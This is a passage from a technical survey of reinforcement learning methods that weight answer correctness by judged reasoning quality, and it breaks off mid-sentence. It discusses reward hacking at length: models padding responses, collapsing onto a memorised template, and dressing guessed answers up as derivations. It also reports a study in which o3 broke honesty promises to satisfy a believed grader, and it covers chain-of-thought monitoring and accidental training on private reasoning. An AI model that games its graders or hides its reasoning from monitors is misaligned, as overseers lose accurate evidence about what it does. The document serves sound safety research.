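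| Benchmark, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math | 65.62% | 71.88% |
| AQuA | 29.53% | 35.43% |
| AMC | 6.02% | 10.84% |
| GSM8K | 49.89% | 49.66% |
| MATH-500 | 56.60% | 53.60% |
| Average of all eight | 34.24% | 36.61% |

The gains are largest where answers are easiest to guess, as the theory predicts. SignBalance made no real difference on GSM8K, where answers are harder to guess, and lost three points on MATH-500. The GRPO variant DAPO averaged 36.27%, so it achieved most of the gain without this correction. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the six-point gain came from only four questions. But SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO on SAT-Math, AQuA and MMLU-math for most of training, so the gains were not confined to one unusually good checkpoint.

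On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.80% to 43.78%. Search agents trained with SignBalance averaged 37.80% on six sets of questions, compared with 36.44% for StepSearch, the best of the earlier systems. They scored lower than StepSearch (17.50% against 19.53%) on MuSiQue, whose questions need several searches. StepSearch rewards individual steps, so the two systems differ in more than how they compute advantages. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether their models guessed less.

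### Normalising quality among right answers only

An alternative is to compute separate advantages for correctness and quality, then add them. *GDPO* (2026) argues for normalising each reward separately because adding the rewards before normalising discards information. For example, in a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better response may have met only one criterion in the first group and two in the second.

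PAPO, by Tan and colleagues, applies this idea with one important restriction. It first computes the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome rewards of all the rollouts:

$$A_{\text{out},i} = \frac{o_i - \mu_o}{\sigma_o}.$$

Then it computes a quality advantage using only the set $C$ of right answers:

$$A_{\text{proc},i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i - \mu_C}{\sigma_C} & \text{if } o_i = 1 \text{ and } |C| \ge 2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

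Here $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality scores of the right answers. If those scores are all equal, the quality advantage is zero. The total advantage is $A_{\text{out}} + A_{\text{proc}}$. A wrong answer never gets credit for quality, and right answers are compared on quality only with one another.

The scores come from the three-level rubric judge described earlier, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Consider a group of eight, the size used in the main experiments, with three sound right answers, one flawed right answer scored 0.5, and four wrong answers:

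| Rollout | Outcome only | Product | PAPO: outcome part | PAPO: quality part | PAPO: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right (three) | +1.00 | +1.21 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Flawed, right (one) | +1.00 | +0.13 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Wrong (four) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The product slightly reinforces the flawed answer, while PAPO discourages it almost as strongly as a wrong one. If one right answer is flawed and the others are equally sound, PAPO gives the flawed one a negative total advantage when the number of right answers exceeds the square root of the group size. In a group of eight, that takes at least three right answers. With the product, it takes at least five if the flawed answer scores 0.5.

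PAPO shares the weaknesses of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of eight is right, the quality part is zero, so that answer gets the full advantage of 2.65 even if it was a guess. When one flawed answer appears among several sound ones, its penalty doesn't depend on how bad it is, so a minor omission lowers the advantage as much as a fatal error. A judge with a finer scale would also produce many tiny differences, which PAPO would magnify.

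Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, the best checkpoint reached 46.3% with the outcome reward alone, 46.7% with the product and 51.3% with PAPO. By the end of training, the outcome-only model had fallen to 43.0%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 54.3% to 59.8%, and SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, improved from 68.2% to 73.4%.

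Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO won 28 of 30 comparisons, and both losses came from the smallest Qwen model. Adding it to five other GRPO variants raised their OlympiadBench scores by 2.6 to 6.1 points. A 120-billion-parameter judge with a five-level scale raised the main result from 51.3% to 54.7%, though this test changed both the judge and the scale. All of these results measure the accuracy of answers rather than the quality of the reasoning.

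Tan and colleagues ran controls to test whether the quality scores themselves matter. They kept the normalisation among right answers but replaced the judge's score with a random number or the length of the response.

| Score used among right answers | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
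| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length | 47.0% | 40.5% |

PAPO's gain therefore doesn't come simply from more or larger updates, because random scores produced those too and made the model worse than training on outcomes alone. This result also confirms that magnified noise does damage, even though random noise should cancel out on average. Rewarding length helped briefly and then hurt. Normalising length over the whole group, so that long wrong answers could also benefit, reduced final accuracy to 1.7%.

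### Why the product did no better than the outcome reward

The product's poor result matters because it is the simplest way to scale by quality. Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for it.

When every answer in a group is right, an outcome reward gives each one zero advantage, and such groups become more common as the model improves. The share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during outcome-only training, whereas PAPO kept it near 44%. According to Tan and colleagues, multiplying the outcome reward by the quality score doesn't solve this, because right answers with similar scores still get advantages close to zero.

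The arithmetic contradicts them, because similar scores still produce full-size advantages and only exact ties produce none. When every answer is right, the product equals the quality score and PAPO's outcome part is zero, so both methods compute the same advantages. If missing updates in these groups had limited the outcome reward's performance, the product should have helped as much as PAPO did.

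The paper's other explanation is that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the large difference between right and wrong hides the smaller differences in quality. The group of eight supports this, since the flawed answer gets +0.13 from the product and −0.73 from PAPO. But one of the paper's experiments suggests that this effect can't be the main reason.

In that experiment, Tan and colleagues scored wrong answers 0 and normalised the quality scores over all eight rollouts. The quality part then equals the product's advantage, and the total adds the outcome advantage to it. In the example, the sound answers get +2.21, the flawed one +1.13 and the wrong ones −1.94. Correctness dominates even more than under the product, and the flawed answer is strongly reinforced. Yet this version reached 49.6% on OlympiadBench, about three points above the product and less than two below PAPO.

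Adding the outcome advantage may have helped by giving more weight to groups with both right and wrong answers. Under the product, these groups get the same weight as all-right groups, where the update depends entirely on the judge. The outcome advantage also keeps some credit for a right answer that the judge scores 0, which the product treats as wrong. The experiments don't separate these possibilities, and some of the three-point gap may be chance. Either way, the result is little evidence that the product fails mainly because its penalty for flawed answers is too small.

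### Wrong answers that beat the group average

The simple product gives every wrong answer a reward of 0, which can never exceed the group's average, but a graded reward for a wrong answer can. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to compare two candidate solutions and rate its confidence in each. The reward was 1 or 0.5 if the model preferred the right one, depending on how clearly, and −1 or −2 if it didn't. In one group the average was −1.125, so a response that chose the wrong solution and earned −1 got an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of all rollouts were failures with positive advantages.

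CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below a minimum $R_{\min}$ for acceptable work:

$$b = \max(R_{\min}, \mu).$$

With $R_{\min} = 0$, the same failure gets an advantage of −1. Once the average reward exceeds $R_{\min}$, good responses are measured against each other as before.

The results were modest. Models trained with CoRPO to judge code did slightly worse on code than those trained with GRPO (65.5% against 67.1%) and slightly better on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%). After training on mathematics, CoRPO lost 1.5 points on mathematics and gained 0.2 on code.

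Garg and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that a positive advantage for a failure inverts the desired signal. The reward itself ranks a failure worth −1 above one worth −2, and GRPO follows that ranking. A fixed baseline also leaves the average update unchanged, so where CoRPO's minimum baseline applies to every group, CoRPO still favours the milder failure, by pushing the worse one down harder. The surest way to avoid favouring some wrong answers over others is to give them all the same reward.

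The problem is more serious when the score measures how convincing a wrong answer looks. Suppose all four rollouts on a problem are wrong and the reward is $o + q$. If their quality scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the most convincing wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73. With the product $o \cdot q$ as the reward, all four would get an advantage of zero.

Separate normalisation doesn't solve this on its own. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, propose PASS, which standardises the rewards for steps, outcomes and format independently within each group. This prevents what they call channel contamination, where one kind of reward changes the scale of another. They report higher accuracy than GRPO on mathematics and multi-step research questions. But suppose a group has two right answers with quality scores of 0.5 and two wrong ones with 0.9 and 0.1. If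 a trainer normalises quality over all four and adds the result to the outcome advantage with equal weight, the right answers each get an advantage of +1 and the better-scored wrong answer gets +0.41. PAPO avoids this by leaving wrong answers out of the quality comparison.

The method of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keeps wrong answers in the comparison but subtracts their average process score from each wrong answer's score. It weights the result and adds it to the normalised outcome advantage without dividing it by a standard deviation, so small differences stay small. If every answer in the group is wrong, however, only this bonus remains, and training still reinforces the wrong answers that score above average.

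Right answers keep their full process scores, so a right answer reached by flawed reasoning still gets a positive advantage if its score is positive. If all four answers in a group are right and score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, training reinforces all four, though the last only a third as much as each of the others. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried subtracting an average from the right answers' scores too, but this reduced performance in preliminary experiments.

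## How models learn to please the quality scorer

A scorer that agrees with human markers nine times in ten is useful when its marks aren't used in training, but that rate is no longer a reliable guide once the marks affect the reward. Training makes every highly marked response more likely, whether the mark came from sound reasoning or a scoring error, so the model writes more of what the scorer overrates. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, uses the standard name for this problem, *reward hacking*, in which raising an imperfect reward lowers what it was meant to measure.

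### A run trained on quality alone

One model trained on summed step scores learned to pad its solutions with empty steps. Padding can also raise the score from a judge that marks whole solutions. As a comparison for PAPO, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on only the score from their three-level rubric judge, with no separate answer check.

Training looked normal for the first 300 steps, as accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0%, close to the 46.3% that the outcome reward reached at its best. Responses then grew rapidly, eventually to about 6,500 tokens, because the judge gave longer ones higher scores, and accuracy stopped improving. Tan and colleagues describe this middle stage as stagnation, but by step 600 accuracy had dropped to 29.6%, below the untrained model's 32.8%. It then fell to 2.4% within 100 steps while the average score approached its maximum of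 1, so a trainer who watched only the reward would have thought training was succeeding.

Tan and colleagues also examined the collapsed model's outputs. One test problem asked for every positive integer $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$, and the answer is 1. The untrained model and the outcome-trained model each solved it in all three attempts. The collapsed model began each of its three attempts sensibly, checking small cases, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it switched to an unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2. On an easier problem it was still right every time, but it used about three times as many tokens as the outcome-trained model.

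Tan and colleagues interpret the vector exercise as a memorised template that the model produces when it can't solve a problem, because the judge gives high scores to tidy, complete working. The average score was close to 1 by then, so the judge was presumably giving high scores to text like this, even though its prompt contained the real problem and a reference solution.

They propose a feedback loop to explain the collapse. Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard problem are wrong. The judge gives seven of them 0 but mistakenly gives the eighth, which is very long, 0.5. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns that 0.5 into an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct proof would get. Long responses become more likely, more of them fall in the range where the judge makes this mistake, and training reinforces those too. Length did grow before accuracy collapsed, which fits this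 explanation, but one run can't rule out other causes. Once every rollout in a group scores 1, their advantages are all zero, so the reward can no longer correct the model. The run also had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

Human annotators had mostly agreed with this judge, but they had marked only the untrained model's work. Even the longest quarter of that model's right answers averaged about 1,500 tokens, and nobody had tested the judge on responses of 6,500 tokens. The judge's context window, the most text it could handle at once, was 8,192 tokens, so very long responses may have left it little room to write an analysis. Tan and colleagues do not examine that possibility.

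### What an answer check prevents and what it leaves open

Multiplying the score by the outcome reward breaks this loop, because a wrong answer then gets a reward of 0 however well it reads. In the run that used this method, responses grew to only about 1,700 tokens and accuracy did not collapse.

Persuasive wrong answers are also a problem for much larger models. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether the company's monitoring would catch known reward hacks during training. The monitoring caught about 90% of them. The hacks it did not reliably catch included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Confident wording does not affect a rule that compares the answer with a reference.

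But an answer check does nothing to stop the model from presenting a guessed answer as a derivation. The earlier comparison of reward formulas included a careful derivation and a shortcut. The model could also write up the shortcut as a derivation, well enough to score 0.8.

| Behaviour | Rate of right answers | Quality score | Average outcome reward | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful derivation | 60% | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
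| Shortcut, shown openly | 90% | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut, written up as a derivation | 90% | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the outcome reward by the quality score makes an open shortcut less attractive than a derivation, as intended, but a disguised shortcut is more attractive than both. Scaling by quality therefore gives the model an incentive to hide that it guessed, which it doesn't have under a plain outcome reward because both shortcuts earn the same.

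The most serious failure for a reward meant to reduce shortcuts is that the model keeps using a shortcut but its solutions no longer show it. Anyone who read the solutions would find fewer guesses. Verified accuracy, the share of problems on which both the answer and the reasoning are judged correct, would rise if a judge similar to the quality scorer measured it. But the model would do no better than before on new problems where the shortcut fails.

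A valid write-up does no harm, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model first found the answer. The danger is that the scorer may miss gaps in the reasoning. Even the specially trained rubric judge described earlier gave full marks to some flawed solutions.

PAPO compares quality only among right answers, so persuasive wrong answers earn no quality reward, but it is still open to this kind of disguise. Its responses grew to about 4,600 tokens, far longer than the product's, while accuracy rose. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-trained model. Tan and colleagues see this as a habit of self-checking. In one example, the model solves an equation and substitutes $x = 9$ back into it. That is a real check, but a model could also learn to add such passages because they raise the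 judge's score. The judge showed little sign of this bias on the untrained model's solutions, but the same comparison on the trained model's solutions would be more informative.

### Whether a stronger judge helps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of stronger judges. The team, at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge decided which ones the response met. These questions had no answer to check automatically, so the experiment shows what happens when a quality score is used on its own.

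In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, the team used a panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

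| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions, so using a larger policy did not prevent this.

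The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. A judge's random mistakes differ from one checkpoint to the next, so the judge will newly credit some criteria by accident. These accidents make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, provides better evidence of harm. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

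The judges made three kinds of mistakes in similar numbers. They credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them (36% of mistakes), credited content the response never stated (35%), and accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. Crediting unstated content matters especially in mathematics, because a judge that fills in a missing argument will approve a miracle step.

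The team also found a warning sign that needs no panel. The model writes ten responses to each question with the criteria in its prompt, and the trainer measures how probable the model finds them with and without those criteria:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\,\bigl[\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the model's ordinary responses come to resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing almost to the end, so it gave no signal to stop.

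Even a judge that applies a rubric well can only reward what the rubric lists. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared responses without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

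Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics is responsible. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is correlational, each configuration ran only once, and the panel can also make mistakes. Still, a stronger judge clearly reduced the damage. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one.

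Changing how the criteria are combined could also help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a marking scheme gives four points for justifying the key step and one point each for six routine items, such as defining the variables. A solution that guesses the key step can still score 0.6. Requiring a group of criteria to be met jointly would prevent this.

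*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which should make it harder for the model to learn the quirks of one checklist. But it can't supply missing criteria, and it may do little about a bias that affects the judge's marks on every criterion. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study such biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge a known bias and observing when a model starts to exploit it. The start of exploitation is much harder to see in ordinary training, where several unknown biases act at once.

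### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

All of these failures can happen without the model knowing that a grader exists. A more capable model may also work out what the grader is likely to reward and aim for that directly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far the model follows what it believes about the grader.

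The test was whether the model would break an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The large difference therefore comes mainly from how readily it became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

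A broader comparison used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and all the versions came from one model's training.

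A quality scorer is a grader, although Højmark and colleagues did not study a reward for reasoning quality. If a model tracks what its grader rewards, it may argue its solutions well only when it believes the argument will be graded. Its written reasoning may not reveal this. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model reasoned at significant rates about being graded and did not always put this into words.

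### The dispute over private reasoning

Many current models write a long private chain of thought before the solution they show the user. A quality scorer can read the solution, the chain of thought or both. The small Qwen2.5 models in many of the experiments described so far don't write separate private reasoning, so their scorers have only the solution to read.

When a model reasons privately, developers also use that reasoning to find out what the model is doing. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning, actions and outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests. During training, the agent found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every environment. OpenAI also found that training pressure on private reasoning can make it less informative about what the model does, and advised developers against applying strong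 pressure.

Scaling the reward by the quality of private reasoning applies this kind of pressure. The trainer may get better-looking reasoning but lose some of the evidence needed to tell whether the model is still taking shortcuts.

How much is lost this way depends on how informative private reasoning is to begin with. Anthropic wrote in its April risk update that it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. For Mythos Preview, it makes the narrower claim that if a task needs many sequential reasoning steps, the model probably has to carry them out in its written reasoning, where they are hard to hide. Hard mathematics problems often need many such steps, so private reasoning is likely to be informative on the problems where models take the most shortcuts.

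### Policies and accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies say they want to preserve this evidence. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI lists monitoring of private reasoning as one of several layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

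In practice, both have graded private reasoning by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards see the private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company did not know whether it had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The only other exception to its policy that the company named was using tools that could read the reasoning to filter some of the examples used for imitation.

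*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind at Anthropic. Redwood estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the problem. It also suggests an automatic test that changes only the private reasoning in a stored episode and checks whether the reward changes.

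Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave new estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the reasoning and were then used in training: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and below 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, but then found more. A news report carried by Webull adds that the 2.7% is a lower bound and that new controls aim to bring the figure below 0.1%.

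OpenAI built a detection system that found similar errors. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could follow the models stayed fairly constant.

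Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about small effects. Training runs are so large that a bias too weak to detect in the graders' scores might still change the model. The bias might also affect only rare but important statements, which a general measure could miss. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had led the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other concerning things.

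### Scoring the solution, or training reasoning to be checkable

One compromise is to score only the written solution. This gives the model an incentive to explain its answer well, but no direct incentive to change its private reasoning. The model still earns the reward if it guesses an answer and presents it as a derivation. However, the guess may still be visible in the private reasoning, so a monitor that compares the reasoning with the written solution could detect it.

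This protection is incomplete, because training on outputs can also change private reasoning. Redwood Research suggests that a model may not distinguish sharply between its private reasoning and its output. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that indirect pressure from training on outputs contributed more to this than the accidents did. Models also learn by imitating the outputs of earlier models, so a flaw can pass from one generation to the next. Redwood therefore warns against focusing too heavily on keeping graders away from private reasoning, since that alone may not keep the reasoning informative.

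Others favour some direct training of private reasoning, for example penalising strange uses of words to keep it readable. Outcome rewards alone don't guarantee readable reasoning, and an early DeepSeek model trained with them mixed languages. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding reasoning for containing enough information to recover the answer, or for affecting the answer, improved those qualities without lowering accuracy. Such training is safer when a program can check the claims, because a false line of arithmetic fails the check however well it is written.

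Whether this is wise depends on what the reasoning is for. A derivation that passes a strict check gives a reader grounds for believing the answer, even if the model guessed the answer first and found the argument afterwards. But that derivation could mislead a developer who needs to know how the model reached its answer, and training the model to produce more like it would not help. A trainer who wants to serve both purposes has good reason to apply strict checks to the written solution and leave the private reasoning unscored.

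## Whether quality-scaled rewards reduce shortcuts

Papers on rewarding good reasoning often conflate three results: the model gets more answers right, its written reasoning becomes sounder, and it relies less on shortcuts. These can occur separately. A model can recall an answer and then write a sound argument for it, but such a model still depends on recall and may fail on a similar new problem. Accuracy can also rise because the model has found a better shortcut.

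The clearest test of whether a model relies on a shortcut is to change the problem so that the shortcut fails but a correct derivation still works. In the egg calculation, for example, changing 14 eggs to 20 means the two errors no longer cancel. None of the six training studies in the table reports such a test among its main results, although two partly measure whether the model uses its written reasoning.

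| Study | Accuracy | Soundness of written reasoning | Reliance on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curing Miracle Steps* | Yes | Gemini as judge, human markers on a sample | Indirectly, by counting miracle steps |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Claude as judge | No |
| Mei and colleagues | Yes | DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Whether a reader can recover the answer | Partly, by cutting the reasoning short |
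| *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* | Yes | Program checks and three language models | Partly, by comparing the answer with the analysis |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Lean checks proofs, but the main results are accuracy | No |

None of these studies explicitly multiplies the outcome reward by a quality score. Tan and colleagues did test multiplying the two, but this beat the outcome reward by only 0.4 points on OlympiadBench, and they measured only accuracy.

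### A rubric score in place of the answer check

The largest reported improvement comes from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 mathematics problems, once with the outcome reward and once with the score from their trained rubric judge. The second run had no separate answer check, so it tested the quality score alone. Both runs lasted 200 steps. A longer quality-only run might have ended differently, since the one by Tan and colleagues seemed stable for its first 300 steps before it collapsed.

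The main measure is verified pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 samples has both a right answer and reasoning that passes Gemini's check. On AIME 2024 it rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, while the gap between ordinary and verified pass rates narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Ordinary pass@1024 must therefore have risen from about 58% to 84%. Most of the 36-point gain in the verified rate came from reaching right answers on more problems, and about 10 points came from narrowing the gap.

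A model succeeds on this measure with just one good solution in 1,024, so the measure is weak evidence of how the model usually gets its answers. Labels from human markers are better evidence. The researchers collected them to check Gemini's verdicts, but they can also be used to compare the two models.

| Human verdict on right answers | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
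| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Share flawed | 38% | 33% |

The rubric-trained model produced more solutions that were sound but no fewer that were flawed. The share of flawed solutions fell by about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

Gemini helped to build the rubric judge and also judged the results, but the human labels suggest that this did not favour the rubric-trained model. Gemini accepted 1 of that model's 153 flawed solutions, compared with 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model. However, the rubric run also benefited from a much stronger model's knowledge of each problem, and the outcome run did not. The experiment can't separate that advantage from the benefit of scoring reasoning.

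Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for mistakes. In one such error, far less serious than a miracle step, the rubric-trained model gave a valid argument for the problem about a point transformed six times, then got one coordinate wrong while checking its work.

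These counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so the 71% fall applies only to miracle steps in solutions that lost marks. The researchers excluded the full-mark solutions because a rubric reward can't correct flaws that the rubric misses. But training against a rubric could make those flaws more common.

The researchers also argue that the longer solutions were not padding, because length and verified correctness had a correlation of −0.24. This evidence is weak, since hard problems tend to produce long solutions and more failures, which could make the correlation negative even if the scorer overrated length.

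The model might produce fewer miracle steps because it relies less on recalled answers, or because it still recalls them but has learned to connect them to an argument. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its training data may have included the AIME 2024 answers. Comparing the two models on a contest held after Qwen3's release would help distinguish these explanations.

### Discarding right answers with weak steps

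Ye and colleagues use step scores to choose which rollouts to train on and leave the reward alone. Their method, PROF, samples more rollouts than it needs and splits them into right and wrong answers. A process reward model (PRM) scores each right answer's $H$ steps, and the method computes

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[H = 1 \text{ or } H \ge H_\lambda],$$

where $r_h$ is the score for step $h$. The second term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for solutions with only one step or with at least $H_\lambda$ steps. PROF keeps the right answers that score highest and discards the rest. One version discards wrong answers at random, and another also uses their step scores. GRPO then trains on the remaining rollouts with the ordinary outcome reward.

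PROF keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible. If it samples 16 rollouts and keeps 8, it discards the six lowest-scoring right answers when a problem has ten, but none when a problem has only three, however flawed they are. It therefore doesn't filter right answers on the hardest problems, where models take the most shortcuts. Discarding a flawed solution is also milder than giving it a negative advantage, because it doesn't train the model to avoid that solution.

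The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had accepted more than two-thirds of wrong steps on PRMBench. On solutions from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The filter lowered the flawed share from 26% to about 18%.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO and with a blended reward, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. They used each method to train models on problems from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

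| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF, scoring right answers only | PROF, scoring both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blended reward did worst in every row. Responses grew uncontrollably long and repetitive, and their variety collapsed. Filtering uses the same scores without giving the model a number to maximise, which probably explains why it was more stable. But solutions that the PRM overrates are still more likely to survive the filter, so training still pushes the model towards them.

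PROF's best result on the 7-billion-parameter model depends heavily on AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. The average across the other four benchmarks rose only from 46.2% to 46.9%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 20.6% to 17.5%. A control that filtered at random did only slightly better than GRPO, so the step scores seem to have helped.

After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the GRPO model's right answers and 6% of the PROF model's. The rate before training was 26%. If these figures are taken at face value, outcome-only training produced 18 points of the 20-point fall and filtering added two. But the earlier audit used a different sample of problems, so some of the fall may be due to easier questions. Confirming a difference between 8% and 6% at the usual 95% level would take about 1,250 audited answers from each model.

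A second measure appears to favour PROF more strongly. Ye and colleagues took problems that both models had solved, generated eight new continuations from each step of the solutions, and counted how many reached the right answer. PROF's solutions had higher success rates on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. Because this measures the chance of success, a reliable shortcut would also score well.

### Worked examples as an implicit weight

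Mei and colleagues come closest to multiplying correctness by quality, without calling a scorer during training. They place a randomly chosen worked example in the prompt before each rollout and train on the outcome reward. If $e_q$ and $e_r$ are the example's question and solution, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid e_q, e_r, x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(e_r \mid x, y, e_q)}{\pi_\theta(e_r \mid e_q)},$$

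provided that the example's question alone has no bearing on the new problem. The fraction is large when the solution $y$ would itself have been a helpful example for solving $e_q$. The average reward with examples in the prompt therefore equals the average without them of

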